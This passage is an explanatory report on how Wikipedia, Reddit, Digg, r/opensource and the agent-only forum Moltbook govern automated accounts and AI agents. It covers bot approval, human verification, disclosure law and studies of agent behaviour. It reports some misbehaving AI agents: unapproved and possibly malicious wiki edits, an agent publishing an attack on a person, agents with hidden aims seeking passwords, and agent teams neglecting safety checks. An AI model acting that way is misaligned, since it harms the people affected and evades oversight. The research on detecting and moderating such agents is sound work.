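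Several reports of a case can rest on one source, so a large number of them doesn't make the case better established. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* broke the TomWikiAssist story, and Gizmodo, ForkLog and Malwarebytes all draw on its reporting. Retelling can also introduce errors. Malwarebytes, for instance, dates Wikipedia's rule on AI text a year too early. In the MJ Rathbun case, AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) is an entry for one of Shambaugh's own posts, so it isn't a second source. Its heading says the agent "allegedly" published the attack.

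Finding agents that don't draw attention takes a deliberate search. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some of the edits were potentially malicious. The foundation had searched for them after learning of other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the edits weren't on pages that general readers see, and the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. The search focused on OpenAI's agents, so it shows little about how many agents from other operators are editing the same sites.

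## Registration, labels and human verification for automated accounts

Wikipedia's administrators could block TomWikiAssist without identifying its operator, because automated accounts there need approval. Bots have edited the encyclopedia since 2002, so its volunteers have had years to decide what an operator must declare. Other sites are newer to this, including Reddit, which announced labels and human verification in March 2026. Its smaller rival Digg closed the same month, partly because it couldn't tell which accounts were real.

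### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Anyone who wants to run a bot on English Wikipedia starts with a public request. Under the bot policy, the request should state precisely what the bot will do, and the operator should be an editor in good standing who has experience with that kind of task. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers, considers the request with other editors and usually allows a short trial. During the trial, the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes any mistakes. If the bot works and editors agree that the task is worth doing, the group approves it and the account receives a "bot" flag.

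On Wikipedia, a bot account is registered only for the task its operator declared, and a completely new task usually needs another request. The account must make clear that it is automated, and its user page must prominently identify the operator's own account. The operator can use a pseudonym, so other editors know whom to hold responsible without learning a real name.

Operators must also answer questions about their bots, and shouldn't use the bot's account to do it. This rule is meant to prevent what happened with TomWikiAssist, whose operator left the bot to argue its own case.

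Any administrator can block a bot that has no approval. The policy also suggests an off switch, such as a page that the bot reads before each edit, so that other editors can stop the bot without blocking it. The switch is optional and works only if the bot is programmed to stop when someone uses it.

The process suits conventional bots, which run the same code on every page, so a few dozen trial edits reveal a lot about the rest. An AI agent's edits also depend on whatever text it has just read. An agent that gets 6% of its edits wrong would still get through 50 trial edits without an error about one time in twenty, and at 1,000 edits a day it would then make about 60 errors a day. The model provider might also update the model after the trial.

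The bot flag could make such errors harder to notice, because Wikipedia's list of recent changes hides flagged bots' edits by default. Hiding them keeps routine maintenance from burying edits that need attention, but it would be a poor default for an agent that writes paragraphs.

The policy already rules out most of what an agent might do. Unsupervised bots generally can't make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. A bot might, for example, "correct" an old spelling inside a quotation. An agent that picks its own articles also has no declared task to approve.

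### Whether approved bots fight each other

Even approved bots can interfere with each other. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted each other about three times each. The researchers interpreted this as conflict between programs whose designers hadn't coordinated.

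Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis and examined what the bots had been doing. They found that most of these reversals were routine, often productive maintenance. Suppose an article moves to a new title and later moves back. One bot updates a link to it after the first move, and another updates the link after the second. The page containing the link now matches an earlier version, so a program that looks for matching versions counts a revert, although both bots worked correctly.

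Geiger and Halfaker's explanation is more convincing because they looked at the purpose of the edits as well as the number. Bots also make far more edits than people, so a higher count per account is unsurprising.

A count of reverts between AI agents could mislead in the same way. Researchers could check a registered bot's edits against its declared task, but for an unregistered agent they may have only the agent's own explanation of what it was trying to do.

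### English Wikipedia's rule on AI-written text

The bot policy covers how an account operates, and a separate guideline covers text from language models, whoever posts it. The guideline's 24 November 2025 version, quoted in Willison (2025), prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors extended the ban to generating or rewriting any article content.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. Quartz reports that translators must have sufficient knowledge of the source language.

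The guideline also warns against sanctioning editors on stylistic or linguistic signs alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. Moderators should check whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies and review the editor's other recent edits.

News reports give different counts for the vote. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports 40 to 2, while others report 44 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) says only that more than 40 editors took part. Support was about 95% on either count, but the voters were a tiny fraction of the people who edit Wikipedia.

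The result was less predictable than the margin suggests. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told 404 Media that an earlier attempt to strengthen the rules had failed and complaints about AI text had since overwhelmed editors. Lebleu also worried about agents in particular and told Adair that one "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

Since 24 September 2026, a check in English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste in text containing traces of metadata from a major chatbot. Like Reddit's Post Guidance, the check would miss an agent that sends its edits straight to the site's servers.

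### Reddit's label and human check

Reddit's scheme of 25 March 2026 requires much less of operators than Wikipedia's. Developers register their automated accounts, and Reddit labels them. According to Help Net Security, software built on Reddit's developer platform gets the label "Developer Platform App", while other declared or identified automated accounts get "App". Reddit encouraged developers to keep automated and personal accounts separate, and said those who registered by the end of June might receive a bounty.

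Reddit may require an account without a label to prove that a person is behind it, but only if the account looks automated. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the company started with passkeys and Face ID. A passkey is a secret stored on a device, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit was also considering World ID, which scans people's eyes. TechYes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown* (2026) quotes chief executive Steve Huffman calling identity-document services the "least preferred" method.

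Unlocking a phone when Reddit asks for verification shows that someone was there at that moment. It doesn't show that this person writes the account's posts or has no other accounts. An operator could pass the check in a few seconds and then let the agent keep posting.

Huffman says Reddit's present aim is to make sure a real person is behind each account, and it leaves stricter rules to individual subreddits. The check wasn't meant to stop people from posting AI-written text. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the Zurich researchers' accounts would therefore have passed. That is probably right, since a researcher was behind each account.

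The check will also trouble some people who have done nothing wrong. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, point out that people post repetitively too, sometimes by hand. Because most accounts belong to people, even a fairly accurate detector may flag more people than bots. Asking a person to unlock a phone is a much milder mistake than banning them. If 4,950 people each spent ten seconds on the check, it would take them about 14 hours in total. The mistake is serious only for those who can't or won't complete the check, because Reddit may restrict their accounts.

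### What Reddit's figures can show

When Reddit announced the scheme, it also said it removed about 100,000 accounts a day. The removals had been going on for a long time, as PPC Land notes, so that figure isn't a result of the scheme.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, reports that Reddit's updated AI systems were also preventing about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. These newer figures cover spam in general, so they don't show how many accounts Reddit asked to verify, how many failed, or how many of the accounts that failed belonged to people.

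If Reddit challenges accounts above a certain suspicion score, it could test the check with the threshold method from the Facebook study. Less spam from accounts just above the threshold than from those just below it would suggest that the check works, provided the owners didn't switch to new accounts.

New accounts are cheap. On 2 November 2026, Novaknown found one seller advertising new Reddit accounts for 9.3 cents each and accounts registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. The spammer in the earlier example, who earns 10 cents per period from each account, could replace caught accounts with 2022 accounts and still profit unless moderators caught more than 18% of accounts per period. With new accounts, the spammer would make a small profit even if moderators caught every account after one period. Advertised accounts may not work as promised, so a working account could cost more than the listed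 price.

Human verification would raise that price if each challenged account needed a person's attention. The price would rise further if each person could verify only one account, but passkeys don't guarantee that limit.

### Why Digg closed and what replaced it

Digg was a popular link-sharing site in the 2000s. Its founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian planned to relaunch it, and an open beta ran from 14 January to 14 March 2026, according to TechSpot. Members posted links and voted on them, so the ranking depended on those votes being genuine.

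In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, writes that spammers noticed Google still ranked Digg's links highly. They and other automated accounts began arriving within hours of the launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but still couldn't trust its votes and comments.

Reddit removes more accounts on an average day than Digg banned in two months, so a large number of bans can mean either that a site is coping or that it is overwhelmed. Reddit also had two decades of established communities, while nearly every member of the new Digg was new and had little history to judge.

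Bots were only part of the explanation. Mezzell also wrote that Digg had underestimated people's loyalty to existing sites and struggled to find a product they wanted. A failing company also has a reason to stress causes outside its control. The letter is good evidence that Digg's defences didn't work, but weaker evidence that bots alone closed the site.

In May, Digg returned as an AI news aggregator. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the site follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, using their connections on the social network X. Rose didn't explain how the new site kept bots out. Relying on a chosen list means the site doesn't have to judge every stranger's vote, but it also leaves strangers with little say.

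### What r/opensource's rules cost people

Small communities don't have Reddit's technical data, so they may turn to rough signs of who is genuine. In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit for freely shared software, banned projects that use AI, are made by AI or are intended for AI. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) describes the other conditions. A project must be at least a year old and actively maintained, with a community and about three contributors. The person posting needs a Reddit account that is at least a year old and has significant contributions.

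One developer had maintained a package for nine years without AI, and more than 300 GitHub users had starred it, but it no longer qualified because nobody else contributed to it. Registered nonprofits can get an exemption from the minimums if they ask before posting, but anyone who tries to post and then asks for an exception gets a permanent ban. The moderators estimated that they would otherwise receive 20 such requests a day.

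The rules also told people who don't speak English to find another community, because moderators couldn't tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. Another r/opensource moderator, who had learned of the changes only from automatic notifications, publicly disagreed with this rule. Wikipedia's guideline allows translation, but its editors can compare a translation with the original article.

The moderators were short of time, and checking a simple minimum takes less time than a careful review. But these minimums don't measure AI use. A company could buy an old account more easily than the solo developer could find two lasting contributors. Wolvereness, the moderator who announced the rules, admitted that there was no objective way to apply the AI ban and left removals to moderators' discretion. Members who break the ban may therefore struggle to understand what they did wrong.

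### Judging the contribution or its author

These policies differ over whether a community should judge contributions by their content or by who or what made them. Judging content has an advantage because readers benefit from a correct date or working code whoever wrote it. Moderators can also check a claim against its source, but they often can't prove who wrote it. A rule about authorship can lead them to reject good work or accuse an honest person.

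But someone has to do the checking. Suppose a correct contribution saves volunteers *b* minutes of work, checking any contribution takes them *t* minutes, and a share *q* of contributions are correct. If volunteers check everything, accepting contributions saves them time only if:

*q* × *b* > *t*

If a correct edit saves ten minutes and checking each edit takes four, more than 40% of edits must be correct for volunteers to save time overall. If checking takes longer than doing the work, even a perfect contributor wastes volunteers' time. That can happen with a well-written paragraph whose citations a volunteer has to open one by one. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* explains that Wiki Education, a charity whose staff check new editors' work, mainly looked at whether citations were real. The charity has also warned that real sources often don't support the claims they are cited for in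 AI-generated text.

Automated checks can lower *t*, but they don't catch everything. OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, received low-effort AI code for its website. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) considered stricter treatment of code that failed the project's automated tests, but found that most AI submissions passed.

Volunteers also don't check everyone equally, and may read a trusted editor's work lightly because years of good edits suggest the next will be good too. An agent's record is a weaker guide, since its operator can change the model overnight. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal understanding that editors put effort into their contributions so others don't have to clean up after them. An agent can produce text without anyone making that effort, and if the operator isn't watching, nobody takes responsibility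 for its mistakes.

Some communities also care about authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, an influential Wikipedia editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content. Making AI-written text more accurate wouldn't answer this objection, or the similar one on r/WritingPrompts.

Wikipedia's two policies show that a community can combine the approaches. The AI-text guideline restricts how people write, partly because AI-generated text often breaks content policies, but moderators must examine the content before they punish anyone. The bot policy allows automated work but requires a person to take responsibility for it.

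Requiring an agent to have a responsible operator is usually more useful than requiring a human author, because it makes the person who can prevent the agent's mistakes responsible for repairing them. However, a ban on AI contributions is reasonable, even if many of them are good, in communities whose purpose is human expression and for work that takes longer to check than to do.

### Identifiers for agents

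An "App" label shows members that an account is automated, but not who operates it. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues propose identifiers that would show others when an agent is involved and could include further information about it. The most useful information for a forum would be how to contact the operator and which other agents the operator runs. The forum could then apply one posting limit to all of an operator's agents, or ban them all when one is caught breaking the rules.

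An agent could copy another agent's name, so the site also needs proof that the identifier belongs to the agent using it. The operator can create a pair of cryptographic keys, publish one and keep the other secret. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, works this way.

A valid signature shows only that the request came from someone with the secret key, not that the agent is safe or still runs the same model. Keys are also free to create, so a banned operator could return with a new one. To prevent this, a site would have to tie each key to something harder to replace, such as a deposit, an established account or a check that the operator is a distinct person.

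Wikipedia already does a simple version of this by linking a bot's page to its operator's account, which puts that account's standing at risk.

### Proof of personhood without a name

Stronger human verification would limit each person to one or a few accounts without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for this: an issuer must give each person only one credential, and the sites where people use it must not be able to link a person's activity, even by working with each other or the issuer.

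One possible design works as follows:

1. The issuer checks that a person hasn't enrolled before, perhaps in person or by scanning an eye. The person's device creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list.
2. When the person joins a forum, the device combines the secret with the forum's name to make a code. It always makes the same code for that forum, but a different one for any other site.
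3. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical demonstration that the secret belongs to someone on the list. It doesn't reveal which entry is theirs.

If moderators ban a person's code, that person can't get another for the same forum from the same issuer. The moderators never learn the person's name, and other forums can't recognise the code. This is a modern version of Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope. Communities that accept second accounts for privacy could allow each person two or three codes.

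The design makes it harder to run many accounts, but it can't show who writes the posts. An operator could give an agent a verified account or rent credentials from people who have no interest in the forum. Twenty accounts would still require the cooperation of about 20 people, which would likely cost far more than 20 accounts at 9.3 cents each.

A credential that can't be replaced would also make moderators' mistakes more serious. Today, someone who is wrongly banned can open another account, and many communities will never notice. With an irreplaceable credential, a mistaken ban could shut that person out for good, so bans would need an expiry date or a dependable appeal. People who can't or won't enrol would need another way to take part.

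### Disclosure law in the European Union and California

Laws can require disclosure on sites that have no rule of their own. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, sets out the main duties. Providers must design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

How that duty works is less clear when a user sends a general-purpose agent to a forum. The provider could argue that it made the agent to interact with its user, and that the user chose to have it talk to strangers.

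Article 50 also covers AI-generated text that someone publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI system must disclose that AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for personal, non-professional activities are exempt from this duty, and that probably includes many hobbyists who run agents.

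California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law covers only accounts whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated, on sites with at least ten million monthly US visitors.

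California's bot law applies to bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or win votes, so an agent that poses as a satisfied customer on Reddit could break it. The law wouldn't have covered MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, which wasn't meant to sell anything or win votes, and it wouldn't cover most undisclosed edits to Wikipedia. California's newer AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text.

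Neither the EU duties nor California's bot law requires forums to find accounts that fail to disclose that they are automated. A community that wants every agent labelled therefore needs its own rule, and volunteers will usually have to enforce it.

### Accounts that do not declare themselves

Labels can't identify an agent if its operator hides that the account is automated. They may make hidden agents more convincing if members assume that unlabeled accounts belong to people. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 active accounts are automated, and 50 of those 100 are labeled. Then 50 of the 950 unlabeled accounts, or about 5%, are automated. Those 50 probably include most of the agents that members would want to know about, since dishonest operators have the strongest reason not to register.

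Honest operators may also avoid registering if it brings only disadvantages. If members ignore or report every labelled account, an operator with a useful agent will be tempted to leave the label off. Faster approval for simple tasks and higher posting limits for registered accounts would help. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, for example, can approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial, and operators can test a bot on their own user pages without approval.

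When moderators find a hidden agent, a disclosure rule lets them penalise the operator for concealing it without first proving that its posts were bad. But they can't rely on the rule alone because, as Norman's comment on OpenStreetMap explains, written policies help only people who are willing to be helped.

Protection against undeclared agents has to apply to every account. A community can limit how often newcomers post, review their first contributions before publishing them, and check sources regardless of who supplied them. It can also reserve its strictest checks for features that groups of accounts can abuse together. A forum might let anyone comment but count votes only from accounts with a personhood credential. An undeclared agent could still join the conversation, but its operator couldn't use votes from 20 new accounts to control what everyone else sees.

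## Measurements of a forum where only AI agents post

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents may post and people are only supposed to read. Researchers have collected millions of its posts, partly to find out whether agents regulate each other's behavior without a human moderator.

### How Moltbook works and who moderated it

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. It works like Reddit, with votes, nested comments and topic communities called "submolts". Owners claim their agents by posting on X. At first Moltbook had no way to check that an agent had written a post. In February it added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people, but a person can pass by giving it to a model. By June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them verified through a human owner.

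Early reports said that an AI agent moderated Moltbook. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which describes a public dataset that several studies use, calls the agents "unmoderated". That is slightly overstated, because 10% of the posts that *Form Without Function* collected carry a spam flag. But Moltbook had no human volunteer moderators like Reddit's, so other agents would have had to do much of the policing.

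### Warnings from other agents

Manik and Wang (*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, 2026) looked for agents policing one another in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as a possible instruction if it contained any term from a list that included "run", "should" and "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. They counted a comment as an attempt to enforce a norm if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". These warnings made up a larger share of comments on possible instructions than on other posts, and insults were rare on both.

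These word lists are crude. "You should read this poem" counts as an instruction, and a comment that agrees with the poster that something is risky counts as a warning. If posts with instructions are more often about security, the comments on them will contain more safety words even when nobody objects.

*MoltNet* (2026), which tracked 148,000 agents over a month, also reports that agents objected when others broke a community's norms. Early hostile posts led to more conflict in later replies, but individual agents tended to drop out of a quarrel rather than escalate it.

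*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days, including how they responded to posts that tried to manipulate them. Only 7.5% of responses were warnings or reports, and 4.9% went along with the manipulation. Another 17% treated the post as an interesting philosophical question. Manik and Wang used the same archive, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

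Agents on Moltbook do sometimes voice disapproval, then. A harder test is whether the agent on the receiving end does anything about it.

### Whether a challenged agent comes back

*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares five Moltbook communities with five subreddits on similar subjects. The Moltbook data covers the site's first three weeks, and the Reddit comments date from before ChatGPT. The researchers searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find comments that challenged earlier ones, then examined what followed.

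| After a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone replied to it | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Someone clarified, conceded or gave evidence, as judged by GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| The challenged author did so, in an exchange of at least two comments | 34.4% | 0.4% |

The search was less precise on Moltbook, where 22% of the comments it found were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the gap in replies from a factor of about 33 to about 11. Moltbook's newness doesn't explain the remaining gap, because the same subreddits were far ahead of Moltbook even in their first six months.

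Other measures also show that agents rarely return each other's attention. In *Agents in the Wild*, only 4.1% of interactions between pairs of agents went both ways. *Form Without Function* puts the figure at 3.3% and cites 22% to 60% for human platforms. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares six months of Moltbook with six months of early Reddit and suggests that the pattern lasted beyond Moltbook's launch.

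Language models can respond to criticism. Zhang, Chu and colleagues used four models to generate 48,000 responses to challenges, varying whether the model could see the challenge, was notified of it, and could take more than one turn. Seeing the challenge usually mattered most. GPT-5.4 showed signs of correcting itself 40.9% of the time when it saw the challenge and 7.8% when it didn't. When it saw a comment of the same length that challenged nothing, the rate was 7.3%.

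Agents on the live site may seldom have seen the replies that challenged their posts. *Form Without Function* reports that until about 1 March, the checklist they fetched from Moltbook's server didn't tell them to look for replies to their own posts. Four days after the change, agents were no more likely to take part in threads they had started, though that is a short time to judge the effect.

This largely explains why studies that count warnings find norm enforcement, while studies that look for a response find almost none. An agent working through its feed can easily write "that's unsafe" under a post, but the post's author may never read it.

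An agent might concede a point in reply to a warning and still make the same mistake the next day. None of these studies shows that warnings improved an agent's later behaviour, whereas removals did improve people's later behaviour on r/ChangeMyView. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) attributes the weak interaction between agents partly to their lack of memory and lasting relationships, which would also make it harder for a warning to have a lasting effect. A warning could still protect other agents that read the thread, but that would need a separate test.

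### Which instructions changed behaviour

*Form Without Function* covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. The researchers used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes, then compared agents' behaviour before and after each one.

On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, agents received a new instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. Agents mostly ignored general advice to upvote good posts. When upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

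The researchers conclude that hard limits work and soft guidance doesn't, but the instruction about unnecessary posts was also only text. Unlike the advice on upvoting, it was a specific order in a list that agents ran through at every check. The pinned message that improved newcomers' compliance on r/science was similarly specific.

Moltbook's ban on cryptocurrency promotion, added on 14 February, had a less certain effect. Such posts in the largest community fell from about 24,000 to 4,200 a day. But other posts fell too, so cryptocurrency's share fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and it later rose above 50%. All of these are before-and-after comparisons on a site that changed from week to week, with no unaffected group of agents as a control.

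### Downvotes and attention to attacks

Agents could also have punished bad posts with downvotes, but they almost never did. *Form Without Function* counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes, so downvotes were about 0.6% of votes on posts, compared with 10–20% on Reddit. But 97% of comments had no upvotes either, so the lack of downvotes doesn't mean that agents approved of what they read.

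Harmful posts therefore met little resistance. The researchers labelled 27.6% of a sample of 2.5 million posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That figure is rough because software extended the labels from 44,376 posts that people had checked. Ten accounts produced a fifth of the harmful items and received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Banning those accounts would have removed more harmful material than the other agents' votes discouraged. *When Agents Talk* (2026) sorts malicious activity on the site into 74 classes.

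*Agents in the Wild* reports that adversarial posts drew six times the engagement of normal ones, based on average scores of 309 and 51. That difference would mean that agents reward attacks, but adversarial posts received only 2.1 times as many comments.

A few posts also account for much of the difference in scores. The four highest-scoring attack posts had about 2.8 million points between them. The researchers' detector flagged 15,915 posts and comments, which averaged 309 points each, so those four must have received more than half of the flagged content's points. Without them, attack posts would have scored at most 2.6 times as much as normal posts on average.

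The scores are doubtful. One post had 730,718 points, although the dataset contains only 27,269 agents. Another post explained how to cheat the voting system by sending many votes at once. In the larger dataset behind *Form Without Function*, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. Three of the four top posts came from accounts that *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) identifies as part of a bot farm, which wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data. The sixfold figure is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary agents prefer.

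### How many accounts people were steering

The bot farm points to a problem for all of these studies, which is that people may have been steering many of the agents. Li estimates that people influenced about 55% of active accounts, a figure inferred from the timing of posts. An agent that checks Moltbook on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it to post at any moment. Li measured irregularity as:

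irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Equal gaps between posts give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give a score just above 1. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group, and the rest in between. About 46,000 other accounts had too few posts to classify.

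But an agent can post at irregular intervals without human prompting. On 5 February, during Li's 14-day study, Moltbook changed its instructions to agents from checking in every four hours to every 30 minutes. Suppose an agent posted at every check, leaving 10 gaps of four hours and then 80 gaps of half an hour. It would score 1.24 and count as human-influenced, even though it had followed its instructions.

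*Form Without Function* also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts that were still active at the end of its study. Its researchers took this as a sign of automated scripts, because many of the accounts acted several times a minute. A person may have written such a script, but that is different from prompting an agent to write each post.

Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, which suggests that people were behind them. But Li also writes that agents on timers needed no manual reconnection and resumed before human operators did, which contradicts this explanation. Promotional wording and details of the owner's X account, two other possible signs of human involvement, were not clearly related to timing.

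The true share is therefore unknown, but people clearly had a large influence. According to Li, security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents, and journalists found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. In their data, 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, and one operation posted the same text under 136 names.

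Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied 15 days in April and May, after the launch, and still couldn't verify that every account was non-human. Only 3,479 accounts posted in that time, and a tenth of them wrote 78% of the posts, so a few operators could have shaped most of what appeared on the site.

Human steering most weakens claims that agents developed norms by themselves, because a person may have prompted the warnings. It is less of a problem for the finding that challenged authors rarely return. People on Reddit often come back to defend themselves, so close human control of Moltbook's accounts should have produced more returns.

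### Questioning a suspicious agent

If agents don't police each other reliably, the platform could question suspects itself. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed Bot-Mod to question agents whose posts look harmless but whose instructions contain a hidden aim, such as promoting a product or getting other agents to reveal passwords.

Bot-Mod starts with a language model's judgement of the post. It then puts up to three prompts to the agent: an unexpected question about how it wrote the post, a request for details that someone could check, and a confident claim about its aim for it to correct. After each answer, the model estimates how likely those words would be from an ordinary participant and from an agent with each hidden aim. It revises its belief in each possibility using this rule, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

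new belief ∝ old belief × exp(15.4 × *d*)

Here *d* measures how much better than usual that possibility explains the answer, in average log-probability per word fragment. Suppose Bot-Mod assigns a 70% chance to an agent being an ordinary participant and a 30% chance to it advertising. The agent's answer gives a *d* of 0 for the first possibility and 0.1 for the second. The weight on advertising grows by a factor of about 4.7 before rescaling, which raises its chance to 67%. Bot-Mod flags an agent if the chance of a malicious aim is at least 50% when questioning ends, and it stops early once that chance reaches 98% or falls to 2%.

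In tests, Bot-Mod caught 67% of malicious agents in the communities used to tune it and 58% in new ones. It wrongly flagged 9% and 7% of innocent agents, respectively. Telling malicious agents to act innocent under questioning slightly raised Bot-Mod's detection rates, to 71% and 63%. The same instruction lowered the detection rate by 11 to 13 percentage points for a language model that read the same kind of exchange and simply gave a verdict.

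Al-Lawati and colleagues tested agents they had created from three small language models, and nearly half of the test cases were malicious. If only 10 of a forum's 1,000 agents were malicious, Bot-Mod would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 90 others, based on its rates for familiar communities. Like the detectors of ban evasion, it is therefore better suited to choosing cases for review.

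Questioning suits agents in one respect, which is that it's automated, so long answers don't use up volunteers' time the way TomWikiAssist's did on Wikipedia. But the suspect has to answer, and agents on Moltbook rarely came back to a thread, so a platform would probably have to hold each suspicious post until the agent replied. The method also can't be expected to catch an agent that has no hidden aim and causes harm by misunderstanding a rule.

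### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Moltbook can't show what agents would do if someone gave them responsibility for each other's conduct. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) tested this in controlled software and consulting tasks and found that teams of agents acted less safely than a single agent running on the same model. One cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

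Group chats and having agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. The experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

People in groups can behave in a similar way. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Among students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The causes may differ, since a student may worry about overreacting in front of others, while an agent may treat checking as another agent's task. But making one member of the group responsible is a sensible remedy in both cases.

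Human communities already do this when they appoint moderators, but members with no special role also do useful work. Wikipedia's ordinary editors, for example, can undo a bad edit without persuading its author. Agents on Moltbook could only comment, vote or report, and their comments usually went unanswered.

The safety specification worked, but agents on Moltbook ignored much of their written guidance. This is probably because the specification was part of the job the team's agents were doing, while Moltbook's advice was in files that agents had little reason to act on. A safety lead on Moltbook would also have little reason to act on written guidance unless looking for harmful posts was on its checklist. It would also need the power to remove those posts, since other agents might never read its warnings.

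## Tests of AI systems as moderators of human communities

Software has been removing people's posts from websites for well over a decade. Programs that match words or score edits did this long before language models could apply a written rule, so there is already a record of what happens when software moderates people.

### How often people overrule AutoModerator

AutoModerator applies rules set by a subreddit's moderators, such as a list of banned slurs or a minimum account age. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied it for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019) by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 moderators. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that the tool saves moderators time and spares them some distressing material, but that people still have to correct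 its mistakes.

According to Reddit, subreddit moderators removed more than 81 million items in the second half of 2025, 68.6% of them through automated tools such as AutoModerator. That is about 300,000 automated removals a day.

*The Gray Area* shows how often people reverse these decisions, using 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. All the data predate ChatGPT's release. Bots took 44% of the actions. About one in seven actions was part of a dispute, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about the same item. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision. In nearly all of those, the bot removed something and a person then approved it.

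A dispute involves at least two actions, so these figures imply that people reversed no more than about one in eight of the bots' actions. The bots' true error rate could be higher, because nobody checks every removal. Most of the subreddits were political or controversial, so other communities may have fewer disputes.

Some of the mistakes were crude. One subreddit's filter for a banned topic looked for the letters "tren" and removed a comment containing "entrenched". Formatting rules caused few disputes, but rules against trolling and harassment caused more because they require a moderator to judge what the author meant.

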